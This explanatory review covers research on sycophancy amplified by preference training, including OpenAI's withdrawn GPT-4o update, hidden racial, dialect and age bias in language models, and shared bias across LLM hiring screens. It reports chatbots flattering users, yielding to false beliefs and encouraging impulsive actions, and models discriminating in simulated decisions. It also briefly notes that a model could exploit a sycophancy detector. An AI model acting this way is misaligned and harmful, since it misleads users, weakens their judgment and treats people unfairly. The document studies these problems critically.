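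Next, Shapira and colleagues sampled $N$ answers to each prompt from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This fits the theory, but the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers, so a pattern like this was likely. They also compared a Llama 3 model before and after preference training and found more sycophancy afterwards. This is more direct evidence of amplification, though it comes from one pair of models.

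Human preference data gives only modest support to the explanation that raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three public collections of human comparisons. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and in all three the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the raters are ordinary users of the site, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits raters from five countries to study diverse values.

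The amount of bias depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Even if a collection rewards agreement only with correct users, a reward model trained on it could learn to favor agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on these collections.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI judges. But an AI judge can have the same bias toward agreement if its instructions reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

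They then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and separately with instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9 percent of cases when the judge favoured the value and 36.9 percent when it favoured the opposite. This gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10, as the theory predicts. But the researchers had picked the 20 values because these seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With randomly chosen values, favouring the value sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

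### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

$$\lambda^*(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at every value of $\beta$. Both kinds of answer then earn the same reward and agreement stays at 30 percent. Of all the policies that prevent an increase, this one is closest to the policy that ordinary preference training would produce, so it should preserve as much of the other benefits as possible.

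The penalty leaves the original 30 percent in place, so reducing sycophancy below the starting model's level would require a larger penalty. Developers would also need to detect agreement with false beliefs during training, but agreement can be implicit, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected among sampled answers.

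### Values inherited by the reward model

The reward is separate from the starting model in the formula, but developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model. The reward model can therefore inherit tendencies from that language model's pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

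Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". Across the ten models and 54 versions of the question, Christian and colleagues similarly found that Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than Gemma-based models did. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of two of the underlying language models before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that it began in pretraining.

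To rule out differences in later training, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly level. In other runs, which used 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, but largely overcoming it took roughly 100,000. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons.

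Pretraining can therefore affect the final chatbot twice, through its initial probabilities and through the reward that changes them. If both favor the same outputs, preference training amplifies that tendency even if the raters do not share it. The experiment shows pretraining's effect on the reward for single words, but Christian and colleagues did not train chatbots with these reward models, so the effect on full conversations is unknown. Preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is not itself harmful, but a harmful preference could presumably persist in the same way.

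### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes in post-training. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

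OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it called this an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect. In the theorem's terms, the new mix probably raised the reward for agreement relative to correction.

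None of OpenAI's formal tests for release measured sycophancy. Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April. Two days later it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

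OpenAI later added a reward signal to discourage sycophancy when it trained GPT-5, according to the model's safety documentation (cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, 2026). The idea is similar to the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose.

### Sycophancy in more recent models

Models released since then still give way under persistent pressure. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against a language model playing a user who never gives up a false belief and makes a new argument in every message. The test used 100 questions with a false factual premise and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. Each conversation lasted up to 25 turns, and a judge model recorded a collapse only if the chatbot stated the false belief as generally true in its own voice.

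| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-premise figures include the 2 to 8 percent of cases in which the model did not give the correct answer even at the start. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the table shows how models respond to unusual pressure rather than how often they mislead people. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also played the user and judged the answers, which may have affected its results. A human checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 88.

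Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses, depending on the model and type of question, so ignorance does not explain most of them. They suggest that models resist stereotypes better because safety training penalizes endorsing them, while no similar training teaches models to defend a fact against a persistent user.

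These results mostly describe finished chatbots, so they cannot show how much preference training increased sycophancy. Tang and colleagues included the base version of Olmo 3 7B, but it often repeated the same reply regardless of what the user wrote, so its score is not comparable with those of the chatbots.

Information about the user can also increase sycophancy without changing the model's weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions from invented users, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of wrongful agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

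### Effects on users' judgment

Sycophantic advice can make people less willing to admit fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the study in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

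In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Their 2025 preprint reported that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. Similarly, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that users rated a strongly sycophantic chatbot 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66. If developers train on such ratings, they may reward the behaviour that harms users' judgment.

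The evidence is mixed on whether sycophantic chatbots make users more confident. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule behind number sequences. Examples chosen to fit their guesses made them less likely to find the rule and more confident. An ordinary GPT model raised their confidence by 5.4 points on average. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, confidence did not rise significantly more with sycophantic chatbots than with the objective one.

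Sycophantic advice can still be better than no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot made 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But among people who began with opposite leanings, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. The chatbot also improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected it to push people further apart.

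These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to avoid sycophancy, because a biased adviser can be worse than an unbiased one and still provide useful information. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people's choices together less than before, but it did not push them further apart than they were without a chatbot.

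Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, so users do not always prefer a model that agrees with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

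## Why a chatbot can reject stereotypes and still act on them

If a user asks a chatbot whether men are better leaders, it will probably object to the question, as in an example from the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025). But the same chatbot may suggest that a husband lead a workshop on management and his wife lead one on weddings. Explicit bias means agreeing with a stereotype that a question states directly. Implicit bias means acting on a stereotype when the task only hints at a person's group, for example through a first name. Post-training has removed most explicit bias from large chatbots, but studies disagree about whether it leaves implicit bias unchanged or makes it worse.

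### Word associations and decisions

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight chatbot models from 2023 and 2024 for 21 stereotypes. One of them, GPT-4, did well on standard tests of explicit bias. When a question about social groups lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 recognised this 98 percent of the time.

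For implicit bias, they adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. The model receives a shuffled list of words, such as "physics" and "literature", and writes "boy" or "girl" after each. The score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{humanities words given to "girl"}}{\text{all words given to "girl"}}+\frac{\text{science words given to "boy"}}{\text{all words given to "boy"}}-1$$

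The bias score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one run, GPT-4 assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and the reverse to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. It assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", for the maximum score of 1.

Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias in the expected direction for most of the stereotypes. Racial bias was strongest for the word "black", weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

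The researchers also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It chose the White candidate for the executive post more often. The models refused about 20 percent of the decision tasks but none of the word tasks, so the word tasks apparently did not trigger the caution that the models had learned in post-training.

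The bias was smaller when the model judged one person at a time instead of choosing between two. In the preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 answered yes 91 percent of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and always answered yes when asked about the humanities. When choosing between two people, the model has to favor one, which it can avoid by answering yes to a separate question about each.

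The preprint also reports that GPT-4's odds of making a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high for each one-point rise in its word-association score. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list may have influenced the decision that followed. Because all eight models had gone through post-training, these results cannot show how post-training affected the bias.

### Llama 3 before and after post-training

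*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes, which link Black people with negative qualities, with guilt and with weapons. The explicit and implicit prompts used the same words and had similar lengths. An implicit prompt might list "walkman" and "grenade" and ask the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The matching explicit prompt asked the model whether it agreed that black was more related to one object and white to the other.

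The base model agreed with the stereotype in 49.6 percent of explicit prompts, and the post-trained model agreed in 8.1 percent. On the implicit prompts, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1 percent to 91.4 percent after post-training. Random pairing would give 50 percent.

The explicit result may overstate how much prejudice post-training removed. A base model that didn't understand the question and answered at random could also agree with the stereotype about half the time, so some of the fall may come from learning to answer questions. Still, the finished model agreed only 8.1 percent of the time, so it usually rejects the stereotype when a prompt states it.

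Two variations of the implicit test produced very different results in the post-trained model. When the prompt told the model to treat black and white purely as colours, it still paired "black" with the negative word 93.6 percent of the time. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the model leaned against the stereotype, pairing the Black-associated name with the negative word only 38.5 percent of the time.

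### Reading "black" as a colour

Sun and colleagues propose that post-training teaches the model to be careful when it recognises that a prompt is about race. In a word list, the post-trained model reads "black" as a colour, so it answers from the old association without that caution.

To test this, they recorded the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B for "black" and "white" while it processed a word-association prompt. They inserted those activations into a second prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. Their score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", averaged over the model's layers.

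The post-trained model scored 0.19 with the ordinary prompts, 0.19 when the prompt called the words colours, and −0.35 with names. This supports the idea that it reads the ambiguous words as colours. The base model's scores were all between −0.02 and −0.04, which Sun and colleagues interpret as awareness of both meanings. But the base model scored close to zero even for names like DeShawn, which are not colours. The test may not work well on a base model, so it is weak evidence that post-training caused the change in reading.

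They then tried to make the post-trained 8B model treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. They recorded its activations for these words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them while the model processed the implicit prompts. This cut implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The substitution worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

Fine-tuning reduced the bias further, to 42.4 percent. Sun and colleagues used 431 examples in which an ambiguous sentence about black and white led to a statement about race. But many of these statements may have taught the model more than the meaning of a word. One statement was that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". A model trained on such sentences might become more careful about discrimination in general.

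These interventions are good evidence that how the model interprets "black" affects its answer, but weaker evidence that interpreting it as race triggers learned caution. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model agreed with the explicit stereotypes 61.1 percent of the time, so it showed little caution even when the subject was clearly race. Its bias might have fallen because associations with Black people replaced associations with the colour black, which English connects with mourning and menace.

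If the model treats "black" as a colour, the main result, including its preference for pairing "black" with "grenade", may be weak evidence of how it would treat a Black person. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever produced it. This is a reasonable standard for judging offensive output, but a poor guide to decisions about applicants or patients, whom a model is more likely to encounter by name. The result for names is more relevant to those decisions, and it is in the opposite direction from the main result.

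Colour associations cannot explain all implicit bias, though. The tests with "Julia" and "Ben" contain no colour words, but most of the models Bai and colleagues tested still connected women with the home and men with careers.

### Prejudice against a dialect

An earlier study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), avoided the ambiguity of "black" by never mentioning race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am". The researchers then asked the models what a person who says this tends to be like, and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" after tweets in each dialect.

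Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. An earlier version of their study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives that each model favoured most. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained text in African American English but didn't mention race, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

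The dialect also influenced decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose to convict 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. No real court would decide a case this way, but nothing in the tweets justified treating the speakers differently.

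Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors added. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against nonstandard writing could explain the results.

One study compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to measure the effect of human feedback. GPT-3.5 expressed much more favourable views of African Americans when they were named explicitly. Its stereotyped associations with African American English were slightly stronger than GPT-3's, but the difference could easily be chance. Human feedback therefore widened the gap between explicit and implicit bias by reducing explicit bias, without clearly increasing implicit bias. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in other parts of its training.

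A simple explanation is that post-training data leaves out many of the prompts that reveal implicit bias. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, argues more generally that fine-tuning changes a model's responses mainly to the kinds of prompt it covers. If so, implicit bias can survive fine-tuning even if the model doesn't misread anything. Developers cannot cover every indirect prompt, and they would not want to erase every association between groups and activities. A model needs some of them to describe history, such as the fact that in many countries men worked outside the home more often than women.

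Some parts of training may also disadvantage African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that the dialect makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major pretraining collections, and that reward models often give text written in it lower scores. Preference training with such a reward model could push a chatbot further towards standard English, though this would not necessarily make it more prejudiced against people who speak the dialect.

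### Newer models and reasoning

Implicit bias persisted in models released in 2025, but some of them showed much less when they wrote out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-association test on four model families. They used 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study and ran each test 50 times with and without reasoning.

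| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest evidence that reasoning has an effect, because Apsel and Jones tested the same model with reasoning on and off. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so other differences between the models may have contributed to the result.

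Reasoning did not weaken all word associations. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and reasoning made no significant difference. They suggest that reasoning lets a model apply the social values it learned in training. Consistent with this, reasoning reduced bias most for the association between race and guilt, a widely recognised stereotype. It had almost no effect on the skin tone test, where "dark" and "light" also have meanings unrelated to people.

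A model may be able to recognise a bias that it does not correct unless prompted. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations when asked whether it could be wrong. In earlier tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 mostly failed to point out this kind of bias when asked to moderate its own answers.

The problem of forced comparisons also appears in newer research. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning separately or together, and found more bias against African American English when the models compared the tweets directly.

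### Why other studies find little change

Yahia and colleagues found that social bias barely changed through post-training, and that the preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in the three model families whose base and post-trained versions they compared. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that implicit racial bias rose by 27 percentage points. The two studies used different model sizes, tests and scoring methods.

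Model size affects explicit bias. The post-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion weights agreed with explicit stereotypes 61.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent for the 70-billion-weight version. In larger models, Bai and colleagues found stronger word associations, and Hofmann and colleagues found stronger prejudice against the dialect. Yahia and colleagues tested nothing larger than 13 billion weights, so they could have missed an effect that appears only in large models. But the smaller Llama scored 97.3 percent on the test of implicit bias, so a model does not have to be large to score highly on it.

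The choice of test probably matters more. Yahia and colleagues used sentences that describe people or countries, where the group is usually clear. Sun and colleagues used two words that also name colours. If a model became more likely to read those words as colours, its score on Sun and colleagues' test could rise without affecting its score on the other test.

Measured stereotyping could also rise because of the scoring method, even if the underlying association has not changed. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, while Sun and colleagues recorded the model's chosen answer, using settings that made it always pick the most probable next token. In a hypothetical example, a base model gives the stereotyped pairing a probability of 65 percent when the prompt lists "black" first and 45 percent when it lists "white" first, so it chooses the stereotype in half the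 prompts. If post-training makes the model less sensitive to word order, the probabilities might become 57 and 53 percent. The average is still 55 percent, but the model now chooses the stereotype every time.

None of these studies tested that explanation directly, but the dialect results are consistent with it. Hofmann and colleagues also measured probabilities and found no significant change in implicit bias after training on human feedback. They did find a large change in explicit bias, so their method can detect effects of post-training.

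Post-training can also reduce bias in text that a model writes freely. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced sentences that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

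Chatbots probably inherit most of their implicit associations from pretraining, and post-training probably mainly changes when those associations affect an answer. The claim that post-training strengthens implicit racial bias depends heavily on results for the words "black" and "white" in one model family. A better test would use names and dialects to compare base and post-trained models of several sizes, and would record both the probability of each answer and the answer chosen.

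## Bias in hiring tools built on similar models

A hiring screen takes a résumé and a job description and returns a score or a choice between applicants. If a first name or graduation date affects the model's output, an applicant can lose an interview. Applicants have long had some protection against a biased employer because they could apply elsewhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that 21 percent of firms were responsible for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. Applying elsewhere offers less protection if many employers use similar models with the same bias.

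### Ten models before and after post-training

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested base and post-trained versions of open models from ten developers. The models had 14 to 35 billion weights. The study used invented vacancies and applicants for 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, with realistic job titles, skills and degrees drawn from large collections of online vacancies and career profiles. Each prompt described one vacancy and two applicants, and asked which applicant the employer should interview.

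One of the two applicants appeared in eight versions with the same qualifications. The name suggested a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation date implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. In one prompt, Tanisha Chatman, a quantity surveyor who graduated in 1991, competed with Howard Cardona for a job as an electrical estimator. Each model answered 121,600 prompts before post-training and the same number after it, with ten pairs of applicants per occupation and 20 trials of each version. The altered applicant was listed first in half the trials, because models often favour a particular position in a list.

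The callback rate is the share of the 20 trials in which the model chose the altered applicant. Bone and colleagues used a regression to estimate how it depended on race, gender and age, controlling for occupation and for how well each applicant's titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy. Across all ten models, the effect of being in the older group was

$$\text{age gap}=-0.021-0.036\times\text{Post}$$

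where Post is 0 for a base model and 1 for a post-trained one. Base models therefore called back older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones, and post-trained models 5.7 points less often. Bone and colleagues describe the change as 3.6 percent, but it is a difference between two rates, so it means 3.6 percentage points. With callback rates around 50 percent, this is a relative fall of about 7 percent.

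The age gap moved against older applicants in eight of the ten models, so post-training amplified this bias fairly consistently. The exceptions were Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5, where the gap moved 1.2 and 1.7 points in the other direction. Granite 4 changed most, from no age gap to one of 10 points. Its base model may already have learned an age bias without showing it. The base model's choices barely depended on qualifications either, and if it could not do the task, its answers would not have revealed the bias.

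The graduation date may also have indicated how quickly an applicant's career had progressed. Someone who graduated in 1991 and has the same job title as a 2020 graduate has taken longer to reach it. The models may have penalised slow progress rather than age itself, though older applicants lose out either way.

Race and gender showed no such consistent change. On average, post-training moved callback rates 1.5 points in favour of Black applicants and 1.1 points in favour of women, but a few models account for much of these shifts. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 called back Black applicants about 7 points less often than white applicants, and post-training roughly closed the gap. Without these two models, the average change for race was close to zero.

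A small average difference between groups can hide unequal treatment. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used profiles based on real freelancers and found little average discrimination against minority groups. But the same evidence of skill carried different weight depending on the freelancer's demographic group.

### The stage that added the age bias

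Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so Bone and colleagues could look for when the age gap grew. In the table, the weight on skills shows how strongly the callback rate depended on an applicant's skills being closer to the vacancy than the other applicant's.

| Olmo version | Age gap in callback rate | Weight on skills |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 points | 1.30 |
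| After supervised fine-tuning | −10.1 points | 1.94 |
| After direct preference optimization | −9.4 points | 2.27 |
| After reinforcement learning | −9.3 points | 2.38 |

The gap doubled during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it only slightly. This differs from sycophancy, which preference training can amplify.

Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest improvement in selecting applicants on their qualifications, so skipping it would make the model much less useful to employers. Changing the training examples would be a better fix, but Bone and colleagues did not identify which ones caused the bias. They suggest that developers create their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public collections. Shared collections could explain why models from different developers moved in the same direction, but the evidence on how each training stage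 affects bias comes from a single model.

### Rejection by every screen

Systemic exclusion means that every decision-maker a person applies to rejects that person. Its frequency depends on how many applicants each decision-maker rejects and how often the decision-makers agree. If ten screening tools each reject half of all applicants independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1 percent. If the ten tools are identical, they all reject the same 50 percent of applicants. An auditor who examined only one tool would find a 50 percent rejection rate in both cases.

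Bone and colleagues used a slightly looser definition, counting an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models gave a callback rate below 50 percent. If each model's result were an independent coin toss, about 1.1 percent of applicants would meet this definition. The actual figure was 5.6 percent for the base models and 17.3 percent for the post-trained ones.

Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about applicants' qualifications. The researchers averaged each applicant's callback rate over the eight versions to remove the effect of names and dates. The typical correlation between two models' averages rose by 0.38 after post-training, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Ten competent recruiters should all reject a clearly weaker applicant, so some of the additional exclusion reflects better judgment.

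The figure for base models is low partly because they are poor at choosing between applicants. A model that always chose the first applicant would be useless to an employer, but it would never contribute to an exclusion, because each applicant came first in half the trials and would therefore have a callback rate of exactly 50 percent.

Differences between demographic groups are stronger evidence of bias because the applicants' qualifications were identical. Among base models, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9 percent for the least excluded group to 8.3 percent for the most excluded. Among post-trained models, they ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent. The gap grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Age explained most of the differences after post-training, with average exclusion rates of 20.1 percent for older applicants and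 14.5 percent for younger ones.

These rates do not predict how many real people would fail to find work, because each applicant in the experiment faced the same rival under all ten models, while a real applicant meets different rivals at each employer. The rates also depend heavily on the test format. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates were below 1 percent for base models and 47 to 55 percent for post-trained ones. Older applicants again fared worse, but the average change in their ratings was only 0.075 points.

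### Why different models make the same mistakes

Choosing a model from a different company may protect an employer from shared errors less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if their errors were random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

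Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In a simulation, employers with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20 percent got none. If they had all used the same model and ranked applicants identically, 75 percent would have got none. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but the models still agreed far more than independent employers would. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor matches for the job.

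Models can agree on wrong answers without shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that one wrong answer to a question attracts 70 percent of errors and the other two attract 15 percent each. Two models that err independently will then give the same answer $0.7^2+0.15^2+0.15^2$, or about 54 percent, of the time when both are wrong. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data with a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each answer. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

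Correcting for question difficulty can also hide flaws that models share. If all the models in a sample have the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies, which did better on some of the same questions. They conclude that the data cannot show whether difficulty or shared flaws explain the correlation. For an applicant, the cause matters less than the agreement, because a résumé that every model misjudges will fail everywhere even if the models have nothing in common.

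In their 2022 work, Bommasani and colleagues tested what they called the component-sharing hypothesis, the idea that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often. They measured this with the ratio

$$H=\frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

If two systems each fail 10 percent of people and their errors are independent, both would fail the same 1 percent. If both fail the same 3 percent, $H$ is 3.

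Sharing training data generally raised $H$, as predicted, though not in every case. The researchers trained simple classifiers to make different predictions about people, such as whether someone has a job or health insurance. They trained the classifiers either on the same individuals or on separate samples from the same population. The classifiers' error rates were almost the same either way, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference in $H$.

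The results for shared pretrained models were mixed. In a test with photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on the same pretrained image model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch had learned quirks of the small photo collection, while broader pretraining made the others less likely to do so. The text tests measured shared failures by gender group. In these, systems built on RoBERTa shared the most failures when the developer left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a new final layer. Fine-tuning reduced the overlap, and updating fewer than 0.1 percent of the weights reduced it at least as much as updating all of them. How a company adapts a shared model can therefore affect who gets excluded, though these systems were much simpler than current chatbots and none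 screened job applicants.

### Real applicants and a single vendor

The largest study of real applicants, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined an older kind of software. It analysed nearly 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All of the applications went through screens built by pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games.

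For each client's screen, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Because these classifiers were not language models, the study cannot show that bias in a language model's pretraining or post-training carries over into hiring decisions. It does show what can happen when many employers rely on one vendor. Companies are now building new hiring tools on language models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers.

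Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation from any screen, compared with 4 percent of those who applied for ten. The screens rejected about 42 percent of applications on average. As a rough guide, independent screens with that rejection rate would reject 3 percent of people for all four positions and under 0.02 percent for all ten. Using the actual rates for each position, Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people were rejected for every position they applied for than independent decisions would produce.

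Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Some employers also used the same classifier, so a second application could not produce a different score. A language model that reads the same résumé for several employers could have a similar effect, but the pymetrics data cannot show how large it would be.

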